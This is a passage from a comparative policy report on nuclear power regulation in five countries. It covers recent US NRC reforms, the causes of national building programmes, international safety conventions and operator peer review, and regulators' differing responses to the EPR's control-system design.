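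| From April 1999 | CDU/FDP | SPD/Greens | Hesse approved improvements and continued operation; the federal ministry demanded a say first |

In 2000 the federal government negotiated directly with RWE about the remaining improvements, as part of its agreement with the utilities on phasing out nuclear power. Hesse complained that only the state government could deal with a licence holder. The constitutional court rejected the complaint in February 2002. It ruled that once the federal government had taken over the substance of a decision, it could talk to a company and make informal agreements, provided it did not issue legally binding orders itself.

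Two dissenting judges argued that the constitution divides these powers so that citizens know who is responsible, and that the federal government should have worked through the state. Gille adds that the ruling may have made such agreements less useful to companies, because the court found that the government was not bound by its promises to RWE.

Shared powers did not always slow construction. The three Konvoi reactors were built quickly in the 1980s, when all three host states were led by Christian Democrats or their Bavarian allies, who supported nuclear power. Federal and state officials also coordinate through a joint nuclear committee (BMUKN, *Report by the Government of the Federal Republic of Germany*, 2025). But neither the committee nor the law prevented political disputes over individual plants.

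### Fewer operators and fewer hearings

French regulators oversaw only one power company, EDF, and developed what they call technical dialogue. EDF proposes how to meet a safety goal, the regulator's experts criticise the proposal, and a standing group of specialists gives advice. The two sides usually settle the matter without a court or a public hearing. This allowed EDF to plan improvements across a whole series of reactors, and regulators usually save large changes for each plant's ten-yearly safety review. But for decades outsiders saw little of the discussion. The regulator can still order costly work, as it did with the weld repairs at Flamanville 3. That delay came from EDF's failure to meet a quality level it had promised, not from a new rule.

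South Korea adopted a two-stage system like the American one, but with one operator, KHNP, and few designs. KHNP can get a standard design approved once and refer to it in later applications. The regulator still adds checks when new risks appear. It took more than a year to clear Saeul 2 to load fuel, partly because earthquakes in 2016 and 2017 had raised questions about the site.

Korean courts offer outsiders only limited protection. In 2019 a Seoul court found that the commission had broken the law in licensing Shin Kori 5 and 6, partly because two commissioners were ineligible to vote. The court let the licence stand anyway, since cancelling it would have been too costly.

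Chinese applicants face even less outside opposition, and officials can change requirements quickly. Even the reactors that needed improvements after Fukushima were generally built quickly. This suggests that new requirements need not cause American-style delays when the builder has steady work and the regulator decides quickly. But outsiders have little chance of finding out whether the regulator conceded something important.

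### Independence, staff and openness

Governments gave most of these regulators their independence long after the reactors were running. French nuclear inspectors worked for government ministries until a 2006 law created ASN, whose five commissioners served fixed six-year terms. ASN's technical experts belonged to a separate institute, IRSN. Parliament rejected a merger of the two in 2023 but approved it in 2024, and in January 2025 the government combined them into the present regulator, ASNR, which has about 2,000 staff. Supporters expected quicker decisions on EDF's new reactors. Opponents, including many IRSN staff, feared that experts would be less free to contradict the regulator in public.

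In South Korea, the science ministry both promoted nuclear research and regulated safety until October 2011, when the government set up the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission in response to Fukushima. The commission first answered to the president, but in 2013 a new government moved it under the prime minister and lowered its chair's rank. The 2011 change didn't give the regulator a reliable way to check suppliers' documents, and outsiders rather than the regulator exposed the forged certificates.

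China's NNSA is part of the environment ministry, which does not own reactors. But the State Council has authority over both the NNSA and the state nuclear companies, and it sets the targets for new capacity. In July 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, sent a team to review the NNSA for 12 days. The team's leader, Mark Foy, a former head of Britain's nuclear regulator, called the NNSA "strong, competent and trusted" (IAEA, 2025).

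The team was less comfortable about staffing. China had 32 operating reactors at the agency's previous review in 2016 and 59 in 2025, with 32 more under construction. Foy said the regulator would have to recruit and train many people. The reviewers praised its use of AI tools to speed up its work, but recommended some basics for a regulator with so many sites, including a documented process for planning inspections and a full programme for overseeing safety culture (whether staff put safety first and report problems). The team spoke mainly to officials and watched inspectors at only one nuclear power plant, so its praise is better evidence about the NNSA's procedures than about conditions across the fleet.

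China's Atomic Energy Law, in force since 15 January 2026, covers the development of nuclear energy more broadly than the 2017 safety law. According to NPC Observer's *Atomic Energy Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2025), it had been on the legislature's plans since the 1990s, and its main drafters were the industry ministry and the China Atomic Energy Authority, neither of which is the safety regulator.

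The United States long had the most open of the five systems, with public documents and legal hearings, and the president could dismiss members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) only for cause. That protection has probably gone. In June 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed one commissioner, Christopher Hanson, who said he was given no cause. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says the same now likely applies to dozens of similar agencies, and National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) notes that the NRC is among them.

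The commission has also lost experienced staff. Its workforce shrank by about 500 people between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly because employees chose to retire, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a report by Congress's auditors. In 2024, Congress gave the commission new powers to hire directly and pay more, but by July 2026 it had used neither and had paid performance bonuses to only 18 people.

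### Rewriting the American rules

In 2024, Congress passed the bipartisan ADVANCE Act, which directed the NRC to license reactors efficiently and not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. Trump went much further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order requires the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on extending the operation of an existing one within a year. The NRC must also cut staff in some areas, limit design changes during construction and revise nearly all its rules.

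Trump's main argument was that 133 of the reactors the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 were later completed, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. In the order, he blamed the NRC for charging applicants by the hour and guarding against remote risks whatever the consequences. But between 2012 and 2018 the NRC issued combined licences for 14 reactors. Two are now running at Vogtle, SCANA and its partner abandoned two in South Carolina, and the owners of the other ten never began construction, largely because gas was cheap and demand was weak. Slow licensing was a real problem, but it was not why those 12 reactors were never completed.

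The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, denies that it has given up its autonomy. In *'Independence does not mean isolation'*, Acharya (2026) reports that Nieh also wants faster licensing to meet the growing demand for power. By May 2026 the NRC (2026) had completed five of 27 planned rule changes and issued a construction permit for TerraPower's advanced reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. It had also created Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for any type of reactor, so that developers of unusual designs no longer need exemptions from rules written for water-cooled ones.

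Several later changes affect who checks an application:

- **Hearings.** Judges will start hearing an objection once they have accepted it, without waiting for the staff to finish their review. They should settle most cases in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The safety requirements stay the same.
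- **Outside experts.** The independent advisory committee will concentrate on new designs and other important safety issues, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reported in November.
- **Earlier approvals.** Since 25 November, applicants have had a formal way to rely on the Energy or War Department's earlier authorisation of a demonstration reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom*, a law firm's blog.
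- **Inspections.** The commission has approved cuts of about 38% in the resources for safety inspections and 50% in those for security inspections at existing large plants, Morgan Lewis reports.

Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the reforms weaken the regulator's independence through White House oversight and consultation with the Energy and Defense Departments, that the 18-month limit is arbitrary, and that the order dismisses established radiation science without offering a tested alternative. They also object to taking these risks to supply electricity for AI companies.

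Their concern about independence is well founded. The Energy Department promotes nuclear power, so letting the NRC rely on the department's approvals partly reverses the 1974 separation of regulation from promotion. The deadline is easier to defend for a design the NRC has already reviewed than for one without an operating record.

Under the linear no-threshold model, every dose of radiation carries some risk of cancer, in proportion to its size. Operators must therefore keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limit. In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping this requirement, which its officials say leads to excessive effort to reduce very low doses. The exposure limits would stay the same, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). But doses could rise if operators stopped trying to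 stay well below those limits.

Two senior Democrats, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, raised a broader concern in a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). They support efficient regulation but asked whether anyone had assessed the combined effect of so many changes on safety. They also asked what results would lead the commission to restore a requirement it had removed.

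The most valuable reform for builders may be the proposed rule on design changes during construction. The NRC could no longer alter a certified design just to make plants more alike, and companies could make more minor changes without an exemption. The executive order's deadline for finishing the revision passed on 23 November 2026. In September, Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed the design-change rule and the radiation rule for February 2027, and several others for as late as March. Until then, companies preparing applications must plan around rules that are still changing.

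## Which differences mattered most when all five countries are compared?

Growth in electricity demand best explains which of the five countries kept building reactors. Demand grew quickly for decades in South Korea and China, which still build reactors in series. It slowed in the United States, France and West Germany before their large programmes ended. But demand doesn't explain why France built so much more than West Germany, or why only Germany closed all its plants. Fuel supply, central control and party politics explain more of those differences. State ownership, a single reactor design and public trust each had some effect, but each has clear counterexamples.

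### The five countries side by side

The table describes each country during its main building period: about 1967 to 1990 in the United States, 1974 to 1990 in France, 1970 to 1989 in West Germany, from 1980 in South Korea, and from 2005 in China. The last two rows describe the situation today, except for Germany's market, which is shown as it was when the country's last plants closed.

| | United States | France | Germany | South Korea | China |
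|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | Low | High | Mixed | High | High |
| Central control | Low | High | Medium | High | High |
| Design concentration | Low | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Public trust | Divided | Divided | Low | Divided | Unknown |
| Openings for opponents | Many | Few | Many | Few, then more | Few |
| Stability of rules during construction | Low | High | Medium | High | Medium |
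| Reliance on imported fuel | Low | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Growth in electricity demand | Fast, then slow | Fast, then slow | Fast, then slow | Fast until the 2010s | Fast |
| Market liberalisation | Partial | Partial | Full | Little | Little |
| Still building in series | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Ownership is high where the state controls the companies that own most reactors, and control is high where one body could decide what to build and when. A design concentration index above 0.4 counts as high and one below 0.2 as low. Germany has no published index, so its "medium" rating is based on its one dominant manufacturer, which standardised late. The trust row relies on polls about nuclear power in general. For example, Lambert cites US polls in which support fell from 69% before Three Mile Island to 46% afterwards.

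A country is rated as having many openings if opponents could use courts, state governments or political parties to stop a plant. Its rules count as stable if regulators rarely made changes that caused long delays to half-built plants. The fuel row covers fuel for power stations. The ratings are judgements, and another reader could reasonably move several of them by one step.

### Fuel, demand and markets

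Governments with little fuel of their own had a strong reason to want reactors, because uranium is easy to store for years. France and South Korea had little oil or gas, and their coal could not meet their needs. The United States, Germany and China had plenty of coal. American utilities later got cheap gas as well, as new drilling methods cut its average price by about two thirds between 2008 and 2012.

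Coal also had political support in Germany. Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues calculate in *Comparing electricity transitions* that the country generated 75% to 90% of its electricity from domestic sources, counting nuclear power as domestic. Coal employed up to 600,000 people in the 1960s and received more than €150 billion in subsidies from 1980 onwards. The Social Democrats (SPD) were the coal industry's main political advocates, so closing reactors protected an industry that employed many of their voters.

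Despite similar dependence on oil in 1973 (69% in France and 75% in Italy), France expanded nuclear power rapidly, while in Italy it never supplied more than 4.6% of electricity. *Same events, different trajectories*, by Dei, Locatelli and colleagues, attributes the difference to France's centralised government, state finance for EDF and existing nuclear industry.

Demand matters because a utility builds a large plant only if it expects to sell the power. American electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s. At that rate, a utility with 10 GW of plants would need almost 10 GW more within a decade, or about ten large reactors. At 2.5% a year, which is closer to the growth that followed, it would need less than 3 GW. Utilities that had ordered reactors in expectation of the faster growth cancelled many of them when demand grew more slowly.

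Statistical work on larger groups of countries supports this. Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Failing the formative phase*, studied when 79 countries connected their first sizable reactor between 1950 and 2018. Fast growth in demand raised the odds more than tenfold, and heavy reliance on imported fuel raised them threefold. A tenfold increase in the odds would raise a 1% chance of connecting a first reactor in a given year to about 9%. Fuhrmann (2012), in *Splitting Atoms*, also concluded from 129 countries that countries start and expand programmes mainly to meet growing energy needs and improve energy security.

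The tenfold figure needs some caution because Brutschin and colleagues counted growth as fast if it exceeded 2 terawatt-hours a year, which is only 0.5% for a country that uses 400. The measure therefore partly reflects a country's size, although the study controlled for the size of its economy. All five countries here built a first reactor, so the study can't directly explain what they did next.

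Germany and Japan used similar amounts of electricity in 1970, but by 2010 Japan used almost 80% more. German demand stagnated in the 1990s, so there was no room to expand both coal and nuclear power. Germany connected no new reactors in that decade, while Japan kept building. Cherp and colleagues add that hostility to nuclear power was strong in Japan too, where protesters had blocked more than half of the planned reactors.

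However, Cherp and colleagues deliberately left social movements out of their analysis, so they can't show that protest was unimportant. The SPD had already called for an end to nuclear power in 1986, when demand was still growing. Cherp and Jewell also worked on both this study and the one of 79 countries, so the two aren't fully independent evidence. Jewell told Options (2017), a research institute's magazine, that political will is "far from the sole factor" and that China's growing demand rules out a German-style exit.

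Market liberalisation changed who loses money when a plant costs too much. Under the older system, a utility had a local monopoly and regulators let it charge customers for most of what it built. In a liberalised market, power companies compete on price, and investors bear the loss if a plant is late or electricity gets cheaper. Britain's privatised nuclear company, British Energy, faced a financial crisis in 2002, and Dei and colleagues estimate that rescuing it cost taxpayers more than £10 billion.

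Electricity markets were liberalised too late to explain why building stopped. American utilities placed their last reactor orders of the century in 1978, about twenty years before some states opened their markets. Germany connected its last reactor in 1989 and liberalised in 1998. But liberalisation helps explain why building was so hard to restart. The four large reactors that American utilities began this century were all in Georgia and South Carolina, which had not opened their markets. Brutschin and colleagues found that liberalisation roughly halved the odds of a country's first reactor.

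### Necessary, sufficient or contributory?

A cause is necessary if no country gets the result without it, and sufficient if every country with the cause gets the result. One counterexample rules out either claim. In the table below, "quick construction" means an average of less than seven years per reactor, and a "large programme" means at least 20 reactors. Some of the counterexamples come from countries outside the five.

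| Cause | Result | Result without the cause | Cause without the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | Quick construction | Japan | Britain |
| Central control | Quick construction | United States in the 1960s | France at Flamanville 3 |
| Few designs | Quick construction | Japan, China | Britain |
| Stable rules | Quick construction | China after Fukushima | France at Flamanville 3 |
| Public support | Large programme | France in the 1970s | Italy |
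| Few openings for opponents | Large programme | United States | China before 2005 |
| Scarce domestic fuel | Large programme | United States, China | Italy |
| Fast growth in demand | Large programme | None of the five | Australia |
| Market not liberalised | New reactors since 2000 | Britain | Florida |

None of the nine causes was sufficient. Australia had growing demand, but it exported fossil fuels and built no nuclear power stations. Florida's utilities obtained licences for four reactors and built none. Only growth in demand could have been necessary, and only for a large programme, since France and Britain both started individual reactors when demand was flat. The other causes could still have made a result more likely when combined with others.

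**Britain** is better evidence against the importance of state ownership than against the importance of design standardisation. *How To Build Low-Cost Nuclear* (Morrison, 2024), an Australian think-tank survey of eight countries, says all 45 of Britain's reactors were built for government-owned bodies. But the builders repeated designs less than the concentration index suggests. *Why British nuclear flopped* says competing groups of companies built 26 early Magnox reactors to slightly different designs, typically in four to five years.

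In 1965 the British government made the new advanced gas-cooled reactor the national standard. The engineers had only a 30 MW prototype to work from (World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Development in the United Kingdom*), and each commercial reactor was about twenty times as large. Three groups of companies again produced different versions. By January 1975 the first station, Dungeness B, was running six years behind its original date of 1971, and three others were between two and four years late, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1975). Britain had standardised on an unfinished design, so its builders had little they could repeat from one station to the next.

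**Germany** closed even its standardised Konvoi plants, so a standard design gives little protection against a parliament that wants reactors shut. *Policy change in nuclear energy*, a dissertation on ten West European countries, found that exits and moratoriums came when protest was not at its height. One route to these decisions was for protest to subside after the movement gained allies in established parties. Germany's 2002 phase-out law fits this pattern because the Greens were in government by then.

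**South Korea** built cheaply and quickly while its main nuclear companies let forged test results through. This oversight failure eventually slowed construction too. Pielke reports that the first four APR1400s took 72 to 79 months, compared with 50 to 58 for the reactors just before them, and attributes part of the increase to the forged certificates.

### Why five countries can't settle the question

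Even if each of the nine causes were either present or absent, there would be 512 combinations, and the five countries show at most five of them. Several causes also occur together. France, South Korea and China all had state ownership and strong central control, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two. Morrison identifies another possible cause, the number of reactors per site. In France, South Korea and China, between 72% and 80% of reactors are at plants with four or more, compared with 4% in the United States. A central planner can choose large sites as well as standard designs, which makes it even harder to measure the effect of each.

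Comparing countries can also give the opposite result from following one country over time. *What Sustains Nuclear Power?* (2026) examined 29 countries with reactors between 2004 and 2020. More democratic countries tended to get a larger share of their electricity from nuclear power, but as a country became more democratic, its nuclear share tended to fall. A similar reversal could affect any row of the table above.

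Some researchers stress causes that the table omits. Johnstone and Stirling (2020), in *Comparing nuclear trajectories in Germany and the United Kingdom*, ask why Germany left nuclear power while Britain planned more of it. Slides from their project, published by Greenpeace (2020), list military nuclear interests and the quality of democracy among the explanations the project compared. France, China and the United States have nuclear weapons, and a weapons programme can help maintain nuclear skills and suppliers. But South Korea has no nuclear weapons and kept building reactors, and Brutschin and colleagues found no significant effect on first reactors after allowing for the size of the economy.

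The results may also change. South Korean demand has grown more slowly since the early 2010s, yet the government has just confirmed two more reactors. If it keeps ordering them while demand is weak, central control will look more important and demand less important. France's six planned EPR2 reactors will be a similar test.

### Building many reactors and running them safely

The causes above explain how much a country built, how fast and at what cost, but they are not evidence about how safely it ran its reactors. For example, a government can speed up construction by limiting objections, but doing so can exclude people who might have found a fault.

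The most familiar safety measure is the seven-level international event scale. The worst accident at an American power reactor, Three Mile Island, was rated level 5. France had two level 4 accidents at Saint-Laurent, in 1969 and 1980, and East Germany had a level 3 fire at Greifswald in 1975. South Korea's worst event was the level 2 power loss at Kori 1, and Chinese officials report nothing above level 1. But national authorities rate their own events, and the older fleets have had far more years in which accidents could happen. The IAEA advises against using the scale to compare countries.

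Severe accidents are also too rare for a clean record to prove much. A fleet of 25 reactors that runs for 30 years accumulates 750 reactor-years. If no core melts in that time, we can be 95% confident only that the yearly risk per reactor is below about 1 in 250. A common target for existing plants is 1 in 10,000, so a fleet could have forty times the target risk and still run for 30 years without a meltdown.

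Operators also record smaller problems, such as unplanned shutdowns and workers' radiation doses, which are common enough to compare. The World Association of Nuclear Operators collects these figures but publishes mainly worldwide results. The figures measure how smoothly plants run, and would not have revealed South Korea's forged cable tests, because the cables mattered only in an accident.

Investigations of particular failures are more informative, though they can't rank countries either. France also had falsified quality records, at Framatome's Le Creusot forge, which made major reactor components. Dei and colleagues link such problems to the closeness between the French state and its nuclear industry, which also helped France build quickly. But the Three Mile Island accident happened at a private utility's plant in the most open of the five systems, so neither arrangement guaranteed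 safety.

### The causes in order of importance

This ranking covers differences in how much the five countries built and kept, but not differences in safety. The confidence levels refer to whether each cause had an effect. The order of the causes is less certain, especially in the middle.

1. **Growth in electricity demand: high confidence.** It fits the timing in all five countries, and studies of many more countries support it.
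2. **Party division and openings for opponents: high confidence for Germany, medium elsewhere.** They best explain why Germany closed working reactors and France kept nearly all of its own.
3. **Central control: medium confidence.** It let France, South Korea and China plan long series of reactors, but it is hard to separate from state ownership.
4. **Stability of rules during construction: high confidence for the United States, low elsewhere.** Late changes were most expensive where many different plants were half-built.
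5. **Scarce domestic fuel: medium confidence.** It strengthened the case for reactors in France and South Korea, but Italy had the same reason and built few.
6. **Repeating a design with the same builder: high confidence.** The effect is well supported but modest, at about 8% off the cost for each doubling of experience.
7. **State ownership: medium confidence.** Its main benefit was cheap finance, which governments can also provide to private companies.
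8. **Market liberalisation: medium confidence.** It discouraged new orders from the late 1990s, after the main differences had already appeared.
9. **Public trust on its own: low confidence.** Opinion changed policy mainly through parties and local governments, and Germany closed its last plants when most people there opposed the closure.

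## How far did national nuclear safety rules converge?

National nuclear safety rules converged on shared principles almost everywhere, and on many matching requirements within Europe. But no country accepts another's approval of a power reactor in place of its own, and there is no single international licence. The EPR's makers offered it as a standard reactor, but its design differed in each country that licensed it. Most of the international arrangements followed an accident. American operators began inspecting each other after Three Mile Island, and governments agreed the main safety treaties after Chernobyl. Fukushima led to an attempt to tighten one of those treaties, but the attempt failed in 2015.

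### The main instruments

| Instrument | Started | Trigger | Force | Degree of convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safety standards | 1958 | None | Advisory for most states | Matching requirements where countries copy them |
| INPO reviews (mainly US operators) | 1979 | Three Mile Island | Condition of membership | Matching practice among operators |
| Early notification convention | 1986 | Chernobyl | Binding | One matching duty, to report accidents |
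| WANO reviews (operators worldwide) | 1989 | Chernobyl | Condition of membership | Matching practice, less closely |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | 1994 | Chernobyl | Binding, but general | Shared principles |
| European regulators' reference levels | 2006 | EU enlargement | Regulators' pledge | Matching requirements |
| EU nuclear safety directive | 2009, stricter from 2014 | Fukushima, for the 2014 version | Binding, with a court behind it | Matching requirements |
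| Vienna Declaration | 2015 | Fukushima | Political promise | Shared principles |

The IAEA's safety standards have three layers. The fundamentals are ten broad principles, the requirements set out what a country or operator must do to meet them, and the guides recommend how. States have to follow the standards only in work that the IAEA assists. The standards still influence national rules, because few countries want to write hundreds of technical documents from scratch. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, for example, bases its assessment principles on them (ONR, 2024).

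Governments can also invite the IAEA to send a team of foreign regulators to compare the country's system with the IAEA's standards. The team that reviewed China's regulator in 2025 had 20 experts from 17 countries, including the United States, Russia, France and Germany, and four IAEA staff. According to the IAEA, the team gave advice on staffing and inspections and also told China to keep its rules and guides in line with the latest IAEA standards. The host government chooses when to invite a team and whether to publish the report, and China said it would publish its report. European law, however, requires EU members to have a review of this kind at least every ten years.

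The early notification convention is the narrowest of the treaties and was the quickest to negotiate. The Soviet government said nothing publicly about Chernobyl for almost three days, until after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. By September 1986 governments had agreed that a country must immediately tell the IAEA and any state that might be affected when an accident could send a significant radioactive release across a border. The country must give the time, place and nature of the accident. This duty was easy for governments to accept because it required no changes to any reactor.

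### Reporting to other governments

The Convention on Nuclear Safety goes further, but it sets few measurable requirements. Its members must have an independent regulator, give safety priority, and choose sites and designs with care. Hibbs (2015), in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*, notes that it does not bind them to technical benchmarks like those in the IAEA standards. Instead it relies on peer review, which works like this:

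1. Every three years each country writes a report on how it meets the convention, article by article.
2. Other members read the report and send written questions, which the country must answer.
3. The countries meet in Vienna for two weeks. Each presents its report to a group of others, which agrees on its strengths and on what it should improve.
4. In its next report, the country describes what it has done about the criticisms.

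France received more than 240 questions in the latest round and sent questions to more than 80 countries, according to ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). The NRC prepared the American report with INPO, the operators' own inspection body, so the report is partly the industry's work (NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026)).

Peer review did not catch the weaknesses that mattered at Fukushima. In 2010 Japan reported that it had ensured the convention's implementation, but Hibbs concludes that it had fallen short on licensing, oversight, the regulator's independence and the siting of plants. Other governments could see that Japan's regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Under the convention they could object, but they could not make Japan change.

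### Why the convention stayed general

Soon after Fukushima, Russia and Switzerland proposed making IAEA standards and peer reviews compulsory. China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a narrower change, an amendment to the convention's article on design and construction. It would have required plants to be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land for years. The same objectives would also have guided "appropriate safety improvements" at existing plants.

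At the review meeting in spring 2014, two thirds of the members voting agreed to hold a conference on the amendment. The United States and Russia opposed it, diplomats told Reuters (Nasralla (2015), in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*). The opponents had several reasons:

- **Old reactors.** American officials feared that the amendment would force plants to close where modern safety features were too expensive or impossible to fit. European regulators had long made owners upgrade their reactors, whereas the American approach relied more on cheaper measures that left the design alone.
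- **Sovereignty.** Some governments did not want other countries to have a say in their safety requirements.
- **Delay.** Three quarters of the members would have had to ratify the change. Governments had amended another nuclear treaty, on protecting nuclear material, in 2005, and ten years later that amendment was still not in force.
- **Competition.** Reactor vendors worried that detailed requirements might favour a rival. The AP1000 is designed to hold a melted core inside the reactor vessel, while the EPR has a "core catcher" underneath.

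The Swiss amendment would have required only appropriate improvements, not closures, and the members would still have had to agree on what "appropriate" meant. The fear of closures was plausible, however, and the vague wording may have made the amendment harder to accept, because a government with old reactors could not know what it was promising.

The conference met on 9 February 2015. Amendments could pass with a two-thirds majority, but the members had decided to proceed by consensus, so a few determined opponents could block one. IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) records that the members unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration instead. Under the declaration, new plants should avoid early radioactive releases and releases large enough to need long-term protective measures. Owners of existing plants should review them regularly and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements.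 National rules should take account of the IAEA standards.

The declaration's goals are close to the amendment's, and arguably more detailed for new plants. But it is a political commitment that countries follow "as appropriate". Hans Wanner, Switzerland's chief nuclear regulator, said the resistance to the amendment had been mainly political, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*. France's regulator regretted that the declaration added no legal obligation.

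### How Europe went further

The European Union had already made similar objectives law. Its directive of July 2014 requires new plants to prevent accidents and avoid early or large radioactive releases. For older plants, it uses the same objective as a reference for reasonably practicable improvements. Its written requirements for old reactors are little stricter than the Vienna Declaration's, but the European Commission can take a government to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to apply the directive. Member states must also review one technical topic together at least every six years. They started with the ageing of reactors and then examined fire protection.

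In 1999, European regulators set up the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association, partly to judge the safety of reactors in countries that were about to join the EU. They then wrote a common list of requirements for existing reactors, called reference levels. One requires operators to review each plant's safety thoroughly at least every ten years. Each regulator compared its rules with the list, had colleagues from other countries check the comparison, and promised to close the gaps. After Fukushima, the association revised the list and added a section on natural hazards. The list now has more than 300 entries.

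This is the clearest case of a group of countries with reactors matching their requirements. It was easier to achieve than the Swiss proposal because most European owners had already paid for upgrades. Each regulator still decides for itself whether a plant complies.

### The 2026 review meeting

The Convention on Nuclear Safety now has 98 members, up from 77 in 2015, and Iran is still the only non-member with a working power reactor. Eighty-seven members attended the latest meeting, in April 2026. According to the convention's *Summary Report* (2026), they exchanged 5,481 written questions and reaffirmed the Vienna Declaration. The review groups made 57 suggestions for improvement and identified 22 good practices for others to copy.

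Thirteen members submitted no report, but none of them has a nuclear power plant. It is more worrying that China submitted its report late, despite the size of its building programme, and that Bangladesh, which was building its first reactors, was one of three members that did not answer the questions they were sent. The groups also judged countries by different standards, despite new checklists meant to make their judgments consistent.

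Russia's occupation of the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine dominated much of the final negotiation. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) said the occupation prevented Ukraine's authorities from regulating the plant. Because every member had to accept the summary report, it says only that one country had lost control of an installation "as a result of armed conflict".

The members also agreed to consider which types of reactor the convention should cover. It applies to civil power plants on land, but developers now plan very small and floating reactors that its drafters did not have in mind. The next review meeting is in April 2029, so any change will be slow.

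### Why operators listen to INPO

Operators review each other's plants more closely than governments do. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after Three Mile Island, because they realised that an accident at one plant could close all of them. INPO has about 300 staff and another 60 on loan from the industry. Its teams visit a plant, compare its performance with standards stricter than the law requires, report each weakness and its causes, and rate the plant.

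INPO can't fine a utility or take away its licence. Its power comes from four other sources:

- **Other chief executives.** They sit on INPO's board and must attend a meeting where it discusses plant evaluations. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) calls the process private but highly critical. One utility chairman said he always knew what was happening at his two reactors, but less about his coal plants.
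- **Insurance.** The industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums, so a poor rating costs money.
- **The regulator.** If INPO cannot get a plant to improve, the NRC can shut it. The NRC also relies on INPO's accreditation of training programmes, which an independent board renews every six years.
- **A shared reputation.** INPO's own account, in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, says the industry gave it authority to press individual members because one utility's actions affect them all.

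The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how government regulation and industry self-regulation can work together. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987 after finding operators asleep in the control room. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own oversight body, then told the board of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, that senior management was to blame and that the company's recovery plans were inadequate. The chairman and the president left within months.

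INPO also monitors plants between visits. INPO executive Jeff Place said in an interview that nearly 70% of plants now need only its lowest level of attention, and that it wants to reach 90% by 2030 (Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*). This is INPO's measure of its own success, and outsiders can't check it because the evaluations are confidential. Confidentiality may, however, make operators more candid.

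After Chernobyl, operators in both Cold War blocs founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which spread peer review worldwide. WANO has less influence over its members than its American counterpart, INPO, because no worldwide regulator or insurer backs it. Tokyo Electric, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, was a member. Before the Fukushima accident, WANO's reviewers mostly examined how staff ran a plant, not whether its design could survive a tsunami. Afterwards WANO widened the reviews and agreed to hold them every four years instead of every six.

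Political rivalry has affected WANO, but less than it has affected governments. Place said several utilities moved from its Moscow centre to its Paris centre because of the war in Ukraine. But specialists from the Atlanta centre, which INPO hosts, visit China's new gas-cooled reactors at Shidao Bay several times a year. INPO has also sent someone to help develop a WANO centre in Shanghai.

### One reactor, five regulators

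The EPR is a good test of convergence because five countries' regulators began reviewing it at about the same time. French and German companies had designed it together to satisfy regulators in both countries. Areva then offered it to other countries.

The British, French and Finnish regulators soon found the same problem in the EPR. A reactor has control systems that run it normally and safety systems that take over if something goes wrong. In the EPR, both used software and were closely connected to each other. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, later noted that both technologies originally came from the same company, so they might contain the same hidden error and fail together. Britain's regulator formally raised the issue in April 2009, according to World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator*. That November, the three regulators said in their *Joint Regulatory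 Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009) that the original design did not keep the systems independent enough, and that all three had asked for improvements.

They agreed on the fault but did not require a single remedy. In the statement, they expected solutions to be similar, "although not necessarily identical", and equally safe. The table shows the outcomes.

| Country | EPR plants | Outcome for the control systems |
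|---|---|---|
| Finland | Olkiluoto 3, in regular operation since 2023 | Backup with fixed wiring and no software |
| France | Flamanville 3, connected in 2024 | Some safety functions duplicated across the two existing systems |
| Britain | Hinkley Point C, two under construction | Backup with fixed wiring and no software |
| China | Taishan 1 and 2, operating since 2018 and 2019 | A separate variant, also with a backup |
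| United States | None | Review suspended in 2015, before approval |

France and Britain chose different solutions to a problem with the EPR reactor's instrumentation and control (I&C) systems, mainly because the design of France's Flamanville plant was further advanced. In Britain, EDF and Areva agreed to add an extra backup, and the regulator closed the issue in November 2010 (Nuclear Engineering International's *EPR clears UK I&C regulatory issue*).

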